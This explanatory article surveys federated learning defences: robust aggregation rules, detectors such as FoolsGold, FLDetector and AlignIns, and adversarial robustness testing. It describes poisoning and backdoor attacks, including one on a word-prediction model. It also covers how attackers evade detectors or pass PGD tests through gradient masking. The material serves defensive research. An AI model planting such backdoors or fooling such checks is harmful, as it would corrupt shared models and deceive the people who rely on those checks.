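# Detecting Model Tampering with Federated Learning and Adversarial Robustness Tests

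## What is federated learning, and what counts as tampering?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each participant, or client, such as a phone, a hospital or a bank, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which merges the results into a shared global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is useful training data but often too private or too large to upload. Google has since used the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the bank WeBank for predicting credit risk.

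Federated learning relies on clients to train honestly. The server never receives the training data and ordinarily cannot check how a client trained, so a client can send back an update that corrupts the global model. Any deliberate corruption of this kind is tampering, whether through bad data or an altered update.

### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. In the original algorithm, federated averaging, a round runs as follows.

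1. The server picks a random group of clients. Phones usually qualify only while they are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The server sends each of them the current global model, that is, its weights $w_t$, the numbers that fix how the model behaves.
3. Each client trains that model on its own data by gradient descent. It takes a small batch of examples, works out how the error changes with each weight, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over one or more passes through its data.
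4. Each client $k$ returns its new weights $w_{t+1}^k$, or equivalently the change $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, which is the client's update.
5. The server averages what it has received, and the average becomes the next global model.

The average gives more weight to clients with more data. If client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples and the participating clients hold $n$ between them, then

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k .$$

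Three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples would count for 10%, 30% and 60% of the result. The server's formula for combining updates is called its aggregation rule, and this weighted mean is the simplest one.

Averaging the weights of two neural networks doesn't always give a usable network. McMahan and colleagues averaged pairs of small digit-recognition networks, with each network trained on a separate sample of 600 images. The averaged network had a clearly lower error over the full training set than either original when both had started from the same weights, but it was a bad model when they had started from different random weights. Federated averaging always meets the condition of shared starting weights because every client in a round starts from the same $w_t$.

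### Phones, hospitals and uneven data

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of federated learning system, cross-device and cross-silo. A cross-device system includes between a million and ten billion phones or similar devices. Training runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds, with 50 to 5,000 devices taking part in each. Any one phone will probably take part at most once, and the server keeps no identifier that would let it recognise the phone later. A cross-silo system joins perhaps 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks. The server can identify each one, and they usually all take part in every round.

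The difference affects detection. If a hospital contributes to every round, the server can compare its latest update with its earlier ones, but it has no earlier updates from a phone that appears only once. The difference also affects how much influence an attacker has. One corrupted phone among millions may have very little effect on the average, whereas one corrupted hospital out of ten supplies a tenth of every average if the hospitals hold equal amounts of data.

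In both settings the clients' data differ from one another, often a lot. Such data are usually called heterogeneous or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Avent and colleagues list several ways this happens. People write the same word with different slants and stroke widths. Kangaroos appear almost only in photographs from Australia or zoos. Parked cars are covered in snow only in some places, two users may attach opposite sentiments to the same sentence, and some clients hold far more data than others. Most experiments imitate only one of these effects, by splitting an existing dataset unevenly by label.

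Tampering is hard to detect in large part because clients have different data. Even honest clients send different updates, so an update that stands out may come from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data, such as the only one with pictures of kangaroos.

### Kinds of tampering

In data poisoning, an attacker changes a client's training examples, for instance by giving them false labels, and lets the normal training program run. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the client's update directly and can send any numbers. Poisoned data also leads to an altered update, so model poisoning can do anything data poisoning can. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is strictly stronger but knew of no formal proof.

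In experiments, model poisoning can require far fewer corrupted clients than data poisoning. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, attacked a word-prediction model trained across about 80,000 clients, trying to make it complete certain sentences with a word of their choosing. To succeed half the time, they needed 8 corrupted clients with model poisoning and 400 with data poisoning. Data poisoning isn't necessarily the lesser worry in practice, since feeding bad data to many phones may be much easier than taking over the training software on a few.

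Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy across the board or stops training from converging. In the worst case, called a Byzantine fault, a participant may send anything, possibly in coordination with others. A targeted attack changes the model's output on particular inputs and leaves the rest alone. Its best-known form is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Often a trigger marks those inputs, such as a small pattern of pixels that makes the model label any picture containing it "bird". Bagdasaryan and colleagues concentrated on backdoors that work on unaltered pictures. Their corrupted models labelled green cars, or cars with racing stripes, as birds. The attacker doesn't need to do anything after training, because anyone's photograph of a green car can set off the backdoor.

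Some attacks could fit either aim, such as one that ruins the model for everyone except one small group of clients, but the distinction is useful because the symptoms differ so much. A successful untargeted attack lowers accuracy, while a successful backdoor barely affects accuracy on normal inputs. Avent and colleagues warn that a backdoor may not show up in either overall accuracy or the accuracy of individual clients.

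The survey *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026) considers tampering by a compromised server as well as by clients. Such a server could change the weight given to each client's update or send different models to different clients. Detection research mostly assumes an honest server and looks for dishonest clients.

### Why plain averaging is fragile

Suppose ten clients have equal amounts of data, and nine honest ones each send an update of +1 for a single weight in the global model. If the tenth sends −1, the average is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, and the attack achieves very little. If it sends −59, the average is (9 − 59)/10 = −5, and the weight moves five units in the wrong direction.

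Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that this holds for every aggregation rule that is a weighted sum. Suppose the server computes $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ from the updates $V_i$, with no weight $\lambda_i$ equal to zero, and the attacker controls client $n$ and wants the outcome to be $U$. The attacker sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i V_i\Big),$$

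and the sum comes out as exactly $U$. With $\lambda_i = 0.1$ and $U = -5$ the formula gives the −59 above. Nothing in it depends on how many honest clients there are. More of them only means that the attacker must send a bigger number.

The proof assumes the attacker knows what everyone else sent. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed that the attacker can do without this knowledge once a model is nearly trained, because the honest updates then largely cancel each other out. The attacker only needs to train a corrupted model, subtract the current global model from it, and multiply the difference by the factor the averaging will divide it by (100 in their experiments). The average is then close to the corrupted model.

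Comparing updates makes it easy to notice a −59 among nine updates of +1, but an attacker can send a less extreme update.

### What federated training offers attacker and defender

Federated training does not detect tampering by itself. The server averages whatever updates clients send, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out that the frameworks of the time did not verify that clients had trained correctly. Federated training can make tampering easier because it lets outsiders into the training process. An attacker targeting a conventionally trained model typically has to slip bad examples into someone else's dataset once, before training begins. A malicious federated client receives the current model each time it takes part, so it can adjust its attack between rounds if it takes part repeatedly.

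In return, the server gets separate contributions from different sources in every round. A company training on one big pool of data can inspect that data, which is a great advantage, but it does not have dozens of independently trained models to compare. The server may not be able to use the contributions, however, particularly when secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, lets it see only their sum.

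A defence can also succeed without detecting anybody. If the server in the example above took the median of the ten updates instead of the mean, the result would be +1 and the −59 would have no effect, even if the server didn't know that an attack had taken place. Robust aggregation rules similarly limit what a corrupted update can do. Detection is more ambitious because it has to identify the attacker. Blanchard and colleagues remark that the server could cancel an attacker's influence by setting that client's weight to zero, but only if it could tell which client was the attacker.

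Some published defences limit the damage from tampering, some identify the clients responsible, and some do both. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) classifies examples of each approach, including norm bounding, which shrinks any update above a set size regardless of who sent it, and FLDetector, which gives each client a suspicion score and removes those with high scores. A defence can also tell the server that someone has tampered with the model without identifying who. Success at one of these goals doesn't guarantee success at another. A rule may keep accuracy high under attack without identifying anyone, and a detector may name the right client in round 50 after letting the damage through in round 10.

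### Three things a test can examine

The word "test" covers at least three procedures in this field, and they need different things from the server.

The server can compare the updates from a round and look for ones that are too large, point in an unusual direction, or are suspiciously similar to each other. This requires access to the individual updates but no data. Alternatively, the server can measure the global model's robustness by attacking it with adversarial examples and recording how often it fails. This works even if the server can't see individual updates, but it requires some labelled data, and a bad score doesn't identify which client is responsible. Finally, the server can probe each update by running it on chosen inputs before including it in the average. In one simple version from Khan and colleagues' classification, the server computes the global model's error with and without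 a given update and discards updates that increase the error. Probing requires both the individual updates and held-out data, a small trusted dataset that the server keeps for checks.

### Adversarial examples and how to measure robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a barely visible change to an image could do this, and that the same change often caused a second network trained on different data to misclassify it too. In the standard illustration, an altered photograph of a panda looks the same as the original to a person, but the network labels it as another animal.

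*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses simple arithmetic to show how small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, shifting every input by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction moves the output by $\varepsilon m n$. For example, if the weights average 0.1 in size, shifting 3,000 pixel values by 0.01 each moves the output by 3, even though no single pixel changes noticeably. The paper's attack, the fast gradient sign method, applies this idea to neural networks in one step, shifting each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the model's error.

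Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does the same in many small steps and is the standard gradient-based attack for measuring robustness. It starts from a random point within the permitted distance $\varepsilon$ of the original image $x$ and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $L$ is the error of the model with weights $\theta$ when the true label is $y$. The gradient gives the direction to push each pixel, $\alpha$ is the size of the push, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit.

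Adversarial training turns the attack into a lesson. At each training step the program first makes adversarial versions of the current examples and then adjusts the weights to classify those correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a problem with an attacker inside it,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

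where $\delta$ ranges over the permitted changes: find the weights for which the worst permitted change does the least harm. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their normally trained network fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under the one-step attack. The adversarially trained one scored 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack they tried.

That last figure depends on the attack. The same network scored 95.6% against the one-step method and 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, and dropped to 89.3% only when the attack ran for 100 steps from 20 starting points. So a robustness score means little without the attack and the size limit. Researchers now commonly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is also the basis of the public leaderboard RobustBench (*VanillaBench*, 2026). Photographs remain much harder than digits. One strong entry for CIFAR-10, a set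 of small colour photographs, scored 88.74% on clean images and 66.10% under attack in the March 2026 snapshot that *Auto-ART* (2026) reproduces.

Models that nobody has tampered with still have many adversarial examples, because the attack exploits poorly placed boundaries between classes that result from ordinary training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues contrast this with a backdoor, where an attacker deliberately moves the boundaries.

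### The measures

Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack within a stated size limit. Backdoors are usually measured by attack success rate, the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. The choice of inputs matters when interpreting this rate. For their image backdoors, Bagdasaryan and colleagues computed it on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three pictures. The baseline can also be above zero. When they tried a pixel trigger meant to make the model classify every image as a "bird", a failed attack still scored 10% because a tenth of the images were birds.

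Two more measures apply to the detector itself. The true positive rate is the share of malicious clients that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest clients that it flags. The chance that a flagged client is malicious also depends on how rare attackers are. Suppose a round has 1,000 honest clients and 10 malicious ones, and a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 9 malicious clients and 50 honest ones, so only about 15% of the flagged clients are malicious. A server that expels all 59 loses the data of 50 honest participants and still has one malicious client.

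## Can the server find tampering by comparing contributions?

A server can compare updates to limit the damage from tampering or to identify the clients responsible. Robust aggregation rules, which only limit the damage, came first, and their weaknesses explain much of how later detectors work.

### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

Suppose five clients each send an update for a single weight. Four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and a malicious one sends 6. The honest updates average 1.075, but all five average 2.06.

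The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately. If $x_j^i$ is client $i$'s update to weight $j$, the server changes that weight by

$$g_j = \mathrm{med}\{x_j^1, \ldots, x_j^n\}.$$

In the example, the median is 1.1. It would still be 1.1 if the attacker sent 6 million instead of 6, or sent 1.2, which looks just like an honest update.

The trimmed mean discards a share $\beta$ of the values at each end and averages the rest:

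$$g_j = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n}\sum_{x \in U_j} x,$$

where $U_j$ contains the values that remain. With $\beta = 0.2$ the server drops 0.9 and 6, and the average of the other three is about 1.13.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed both rules and tested them on handwritten digits divided at random among 40 machines. Two machines trained on false labels, with each digit $d$ relabelled as $9-d$. The accuracy of a simple classifier fell from 88.0% to 76.8% under plain averaging, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. To use the trimmed mean safely, the server must set $\beta$ at least as high as the share of malicious clients, which it usually has to guess. The median doesn't require this guess, but its proven error bound is worse when each client has few examples.

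Both rules treat every weight separately. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates and adopts a single one. If the server expects at most $f$ malicious clients among $n$, it gives each update $V_i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2,$$

where $N(i)$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $V_i$, and it chooses the update with the lowest score. In the example $n=5$ and $f=1$, so only the two nearest neighbours count. The update 1.0 scores $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$. The updates 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.05 each, 1.3 scores 0.13, and 6 scores 46.1. The server therefore adopts 1.0.

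Krum ignores distant updates because two attackers could otherwise work together to get a malicious update chosen. Suppose five honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, one attacker sends 114.5, and an accomplice sends 20. The mean of all seven is exactly 20, and the mean of a set of numbers has the smallest total squared distance to them. A rule that chose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others would therefore choose the accomplice's 20. Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours only. The accomplice's 20 scores more than 1,000, while 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 tie for the lowest score at 0.06, so Krum selects one of those three.

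Krum adopts only one update, which wastes the work of every other honest client. A variant, MultiKrum, averages several low-scoring updates instead. In the first example, dropping only the highest-scoring update gives 1.075, which equals the honest average. Practitioners preferred MultiKrum for years without a proof that it was robust. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, with error bounds that are never worse than Krum's and are better in realistic conditions.

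### How many attackers each rule tolerates

Krum compares updates by overall distance, which can let an attacker hide a large change to a single weight in a large model. Suppose two honest updates differ by 0.01 in each of a million weights. The distance between them is $\sqrt{10^6 \times 0.01^2} = 10$. An attacker can copy one of these updates and change one weight by 10, a thousand times the usual difference, and the result will be no farther from the copied update than the other honest update is.

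*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduced the Bulyan rule to close this gap. The server first selects $n-2f$ updates by repeatedly running Krum or a similar rule. Then, for each weight, it averages the $n-4f$ selected values nearest to their median. The second step removes the one extreme value that the distance comparison missed, but Bulyan tolerates far fewer attackers than Krum alone.

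| Rule | Condition, with $f$ malicious clients among $n$ | Most malicious clients allowed among 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $f < n/2$ | 9 |
| Trimmed mean | $f/n \le \beta < 1/2$ | 9 |
| Krum | $n > 2f+2$ | 8 |
| Bulyan | $n \ge 4f+3$ | 4 |

All four rules need an honest majority. Krum's proof also needs the honest updates to be close to one another. It requires $\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert$, where $g$ is the true gradient, $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance of an honest update from it, and $\eta$ is a factor that depends on the numbers of clients and attackers. For 20 clients with 4 attackers, Blanchard and colleagues' formula gives $\eta \approx 9.5$, so the typical distance has to be less than about a tenth of the gradient's length. Clients can reduce the random part of this distance by training on larger batches, but not the part that comes from having different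 data. The proof also assumes that all honest updates come from the same distribution.

The limit on attackers applies to the clients in each round, and a server that draws them at random can't guarantee it. Suppose 35% of a large population is malicious and the server draws five clients per round. The chance that at least three of them are malicious is

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,0.35^i\,0.65^{5-i} \approx 0.181 + 0.049 + 0.005 = 0.235.$$

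So attackers hold a majority in about 23.5% of rounds, even though they are well short of a majority in the population. If three of the five clients in a round are attackers and submit the same value, that value becomes the median. Over ten rounds, the chance of at least one round with an attacker majority is $1 - 0.765^{10}$, or about 93%. Krum is more vulnerable because it tolerates only one attacker among five, and two or more are present in 57% of rounds.

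Drawing more clients per round makes an attacker majority less likely. With 50 clients, attackers from the same population get a majority in only about 1% of rounds. But phone-based training runs for at least 500 rounds, so the chance of an attacker majority in at least one round is still above 99%.

### Clients that resemble each other, and clients that contradict themselves

An honest majority is an especially weak assumption if an attacker can register unlimited fake clients, known as sybils. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding a single digit. Adding one sybil that trained on 1s labelled as 7s made the model misread 35.9% of 1s as 7s. Adding a second raised that to 96.2%, because the sybils then outnumbered the only honest client that had any 1s.

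Their defence, FoolsGold, uses the sybils' numbers against them. Clients that work for the same attacker push the model the same way, whereas honest clients with different data push it in different ways. The server adds up each client's past updates to get a total $H_i$. It then compares these totals by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each client gets a starting weight of

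$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \ne i} \cos(H_i, H_j).$$

Two sybils with a similarity of 0.98 start with a weight of 0.02, while an honest client whose closest match has a similarity of 0.2 starts with 0.8. The server scales the weights so that the largest is 1, then exaggerates the differences between them, which reduces the sybils' weights to zero. A further correction protects honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil.

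FoolsGold withstood an attack by 990 sybils with only 10 honest clients present. Fung and colleagues found that it did worst against a lone attacker, because it detects attackers by how similar their contributions are, and recommended combining it with a rule such as MultiKrum. In one lone-attacker test, it also penalised an honest client.

*FLDetector* (2022) compares each client with its own past instead. An honest client's update changes from round to round in a fairly predictable way, because it keeps computing gradients on the same data while the global model moves. If client $i$ sent $g_i^{t-1}$ last time, the server predicts

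$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = g_i^{t-1} + \hat H^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}),$$

where $w_t - w_{t-1}$ is the latest change in the global model and $\hat H^t$ is an estimate of how gradients respond to such changes. An attacker who makes up updates to do damage has no reason to follow this pattern. The server averages each client's prediction errors over recent rounds into a suspicion score and checks whether the scores fall into distinct groups. If they do, it removes the group with the higher scores and restarts training without those clients.

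The restart matters because a score built up over several rounds comes too late to stop the first corrupted updates. The method also needs returning clients that the server can recognise, so it suits cross-silo systems better than cross-device ones. FoolsGold can compare updates from a single round, as Fung and colleagues did in most of their experiments, but sybils that train on different random batches can look less alike in one round than over many.

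### Direction and sign: AlignIns

Backdoors are harder to detect than the attacks that motivated Krum, because a backdoored client also trains the model to do its normal job. The client's update can therefore have an ordinary size and almost the usual direction. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, CVPR 2025) describes a filter called AlignIns that checks the direction of each update in two ways. AlignIns needs no record of clients' past behaviour, so they can stay anonymous. In each round, the server does the following:

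1. It computes the cosine similarity between each update and the current global model's weights. Malicious clients tend to have similar values to one another, and these differ from the honest ones.
2. It takes a vote on each weight: if most clients want to increase the weight, the majority sign is plus, and otherwise minus. It then looks at the 30% of weights that a given client changed most and computes the share whose sign agrees with the majority. Leaving out the other 70% prevents many unimportant weights from hiding a few important ones.
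3. It converts both values into outlier scores, $(x - \text{median})/\text{standard deviation}$, and rejects any client whose score on either is above 1 or below −1. A client can therefore fail by agreeing with the majority too much.
4. It shrinks any remaining update that is longer than the median length of those left, and averages the results.

The main tests had 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, and used CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10. The attackers added a plus-shaped trigger to 30% or 50% of their images. Xu and colleagues tried three attacks. Badnet uses the whole trigger, DBA gives each malicious client one piece of it, and Neurotoxin tampers only with weights that the previous round's combined update changed little. The table shows the average attack success rate over the six combinations when all clients had similar data. The "perfect filter"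 is a hypothetical server that knows exactly which clients to exclude.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy without attack | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 89.5% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| MultiKrum | 87.0% | 56.6% | 34.2% |
| FoolsGold | 89.5% | 42.6% | 70.8% |
| RLR | 79.2% | 2.9% | 52.5% |
| Lockdown | 88.6% | 6.9% | 27.4% |
| AlignIns | 88.6% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
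| Perfect filter | 89.5% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

RLR reverses the change to any weight where the signs of the clients' updates disagree too much, which also destroys useful learning. Lockdown, the closest competing method on CIFAR-10, requires clients to do extra computation.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. With 30% of the attackers' images poisoned, Badnet succeeded against MultiKrum 81.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 but 1.3% of the time on CIFAR-100, where Neurotoxin succeeded 99.8% of the time. Testing only one attack on one dataset could therefore have made MultiKrum seem much more or much less effective than it was on average.

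AlignIns also did well when the server drew 20 clients per round from a pool of 100. Badnet succeeded against it 0.9% of the time with similar client data and 1.9% with heterogeneous data, compared with 99.99% in both cases against FoolsGold. The attackers were a smaller minority here than in the sampling example above. If 20 of the 100 clients are malicious, they make up a majority of the 20 drawn in only about one round in 12,500. However, the robustness proof for AlignIns requires that fewer than a third of the drawn clients be malicious, and random draws break that condition in about 6% of rounds.

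It is less clear how much of this success comes from detection. When clients had similar data, either direction check was almost enough alone. With heterogeneous data, Badnet succeeded 94.1% of the time against the sign check alone, 77.6% against the cosine check alone, and 47.0% against both together. The rate fell to 1.7% only when Xu and colleagues added the final shrinking step. That step doesn't identify attackers, so with heterogeneous data AlignIns depended heavily on limiting the damage from updates that its filter had let through.

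Detection is also sensitive to the cut-off for outlier scores. In the supplement to *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, loosening it from 1 to 2 on heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data raised Badnet's success rate from 1.7% to 57.5%. Tightening it can also weaken the defense. When only the cosine check's cut-off went from 1 to 0.5, the success rate of an attack that keeps malicious models close to the global one rose from 2.3% to 63.6%. On CIFAR-100, none of these changes made much difference. A real server would have to choose the cut-off without knowing which attack to expect.

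A cut-off of 1 is strict because, if honest clients' scores followed a bell curve, each check would reject about a third of them even with no attacker present. The loss of accuracy was small when clients had similar data, but it was about four percentage points on heterogeneous CIFAR-100 data (59.2% against 63.3% for plain averaging). These tests measured the finished model, not how many rejected clients were malicious, so they support using AlignIns to protect a model more than using it to accuse a client.

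### Clustering around clients known to be honest

The server can also compare updates by sorting them into groups and keeping the honest group. Early versions split the updates into two clusters and trusted the larger one. This discards honest clients when nobody is attacking, and it picks the wrong cluster when attackers are the majority. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by assuming that the server can already identify at least two honest clients.

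The server reduces each update to a point on a plane, using the two directions in which the updates differ most. It then clusters points that have enough neighbours within a set radius. It bases that radius on the distances between the clients it trusts, so the radius adjusts as training proceeds. The server treats the cluster that contains the trusted clients, or lies closest to them, as honest.

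Some honest clients with unusual data will fall outside this cluster. To recover them, a small neural network generates artificial points around the cluster's edge and the server repeats the grouping, so an isolated honest point can join the cluster through an artificial neighbour. The server then rejects the points that are still isolated, discards the artificial ones, and averages the updates in the honest cluster.

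Zhang and colleagues tested EnCAgg on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, of which either 2 or 12 were malicious. The malicious clients could behave honestly in some rounds to avoid suspicion. One attack, LIE, makes small changes in the direction opposite to the honest average. Another, Min-Max, does as much harm as possible while staying within a set distance of the honest updates. The table shows the global model's accuracy.

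| Method | No attack | LIE, 2 of 20 malicious | Min-Max, 2 of 20 | LIE, 12 of 20 | Min-Max, 12 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82.0% | 37.1% | 43.3% | 16.8% | 15.6% |
| Median | 62.1% | 31.9% | 32.6% | 16.5% | 17.2% |
| Krum | 73.5% | 73.3% | 71.4% | 17.2% | 17.1% |
| FLGuardian | 81.4% | 80.4% | 80.1% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 81.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 80.4% |

The median did worse than plain averaging under both attacks, even though 18 of the 20 clients were honest, well above the majority it requires. An honest majority limits how far attackers can move the median in any one round, but they can still move it a little every round, and those small shifts can add up.

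With only two attackers, EnCAgg was less than one percentage point ahead of FLGuardian, an earlier clustering method. Its lead was larger when attackers were the majority, but there it used information that FLGuardian didn't have. On a news-recommendation task with 50 clients, EnCAgg's AUC fell only from 65.2% without an attack to 62.3% with 80% of the clients malicious. AUC is the chance that the model ranks an article the reader wants above one the reader doesn't.

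A consortium of hospitals might be able to vouch for a few members, but that would be much harder for a server that trains on millions of anonymous phones. The comparison also omits an obvious baseline, in which the server averages contributions only from clients it already trusts, so it is hard to say how much the clustering adds when most clients are malicious. The attacks tested all aimed to make the model worse at its normal task, and Zhang and colleagues measured only its performance on that task, which a backdoor can leave almost unchanged.

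## Does passing an adversarial robustness test show that a model is sound?

Instead of comparing updates, a server can track the global model's robust accuracy and treat a sudden drop as a sign of tampering. This works only if the model is somewhat robust to begin with. Ordinary training produces almost no robustness, so researchers have mostly studied the test together with federated adversarial training, in which clients train on adversarial examples.

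### Adversarial training across many clients

Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020) took what they believed were the first steps in this direction in *FAT*. Each client runs PGD against its current copy of the model and trains on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples. With 51 clients all taking part in every round, robust accuracy was nearly as high as with pooled data on MNIST (90.9% against 92.8%) and CIFAR-10 (35.6% against 38.6%). The gap was wider on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes (69.4% against 80.4%).

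A more realistic experiment used handwriting from 3,500 people, with only three clients in each round. Training didn't converge when half or all of the examples were adversarial, so Zizzo and colleagues started with 10% for 200 rounds and then switched to 80%. The final model reached a robust accuracy of 33.7%. When they re-evaluated with a longer PGD attack and more random starting points, robust accuracy on this dataset fell by a further 10–20%, for reasons they couldn't explain. This drop occurred without any tampering, so a server that compares scores between rounds has to keep its attack settings exactly the same.

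### A model that only looks robust

Zizzo and colleagues then let attackers control as many clients as each aggregation rule should withstand: 24 of the 51 for Krum and the trimmed mean, and 12 for Bulyan. Against the trimmed mean and Bulyan, the attackers shifted all their updates slightly to one side of the average. Against Krum, which adopts a single client's update, they tried to have a specially prepared model selected. The table shows the results on MNIST.

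| Aggregation rule | Attack | Accuracy on clean digits | Robust accuracy, standard PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | None | 99.1% | 90.9% |
| Trimmed mean | None | 99.0% | 92.8% |
| Trimmed mean | Shifted updates | 94.0% | 46.2% |
| Bulyan | None | 99.1% | 92.7% |
| Bulyan | Shifted updates | 96.6% | 79.0% |
| Krum | None | 97.4% | 81.8% |
| Krum | Prepared model | 88.4% | 82.0% |

The PGD test clearly revealed the shifted updates, because robust accuracy fell much further than clean accuracy. It failed completely for the prepared model, which scored 81.99% on the test, slightly more than the honest model, but only 0.29% under an attack suited to its weakness. On Fashion-MNIST, the prepared model's two scores were 67.41% and 4.19%.

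The model looked robust only because PGD got no useful gradient from it, a problem called gradient masking. A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If there are two classes and the correct one scores 5 higher, the other class's probability is about $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, and the gradient shows which pixel changes would raise it. If the difference is 500, the probability is about $e^{-500}$, or $10^{-217}$. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds both the probability and the gradient to zero. The sign of the gradient in the PGD formula is then zero, and the attack never leaves its starting point.

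A model can score the correct class far above the others and still not be robust. If all its scores are very large, a small change to the image can also shift them enough to give a wrong class the highest score. The stronger attack can find those changes because it scales the scores down to an ordinary size before computing the gradient.

Zizzo and colleagues also tried adversarial examples made without using the model's own gradient. These reduced accuracy to 12.6% on MNIST and 33.7% on Fashion-MNIST. An attack with full access to a model should do at least as much damage as one without it, so this result is a useful warning sign. AutoAttack includes one attack that uses no gradients and one that is insensitive to the scale of the model's scores, so it would probably have revealed the model's weakness.

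The aggregation rule also mattered. The prepared model didn't get through the trimmed mean or Bulyan, because both combine many updates and so blur the precise adjustments it depended on.

### Removing robustness on purpose

Some attackers may not need to pass a robustness test, because many servers check only ordinary accuracy. Kim, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, studied attackers who replace an adversarially trained model with an ordinary one. The replacement still works on clean inputs but is vulnerable to adversarial examples. In the simplest version, a single client scales up its update, as in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoor attacks.

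| Dataset | Clean accuracy, before and after | Robust accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.5%, 85.0% | 42.7%, 0.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.5%, 38.9% | 10.6%, 0.4% |
| CelebA (photographs of celebrities) | 80.9%, 82.2% | 51.6%, 0.1% |
| FakeNewsNet (true and false news articles) | 72.8%, 78.6% | 38.0%, 5.6% |

Clean accuracy went up on three of the four datasets. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs, and the attack reversed that loss along with the gain in robustness. A server that measured only clean accuracy would have recorded an improvement, but a standard PGD test would have caught the change immediately. The test is therefore worth running, even though a masked model can pass it.

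Robust aggregation stops the single-round version of the attack, keeping robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 42.3% with the trimmed mean and 41.6% with the median. But attackers can also work gradually. When Kim and colleagues mixed the weights of a robust model and an ordinary one in varying proportions, robustness declined smoothly, and most layers of the two networks gave nearly identical outputs. So attackers can move the global model a small step towards the ordinary one in each round, with updates that don't stand out much.

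The next table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 rounds of this. Kim and colleagues proposed the hybrid rule, a defence that uses the median for five influential layers out of 21 and the trimmed mean for the rest.

| Malicious clients | Share trimmed from each end | Trimmed mean | Hybrid rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 40 | 5% | 1.1% | 7.8% |
| 5 of 40 | 10% | 12.0% | 22.5% |
| 10 of 40 | 10% | 1.0% | 8.1% |
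| 10 of 40 | 20% | 12.1% | 23.7% |

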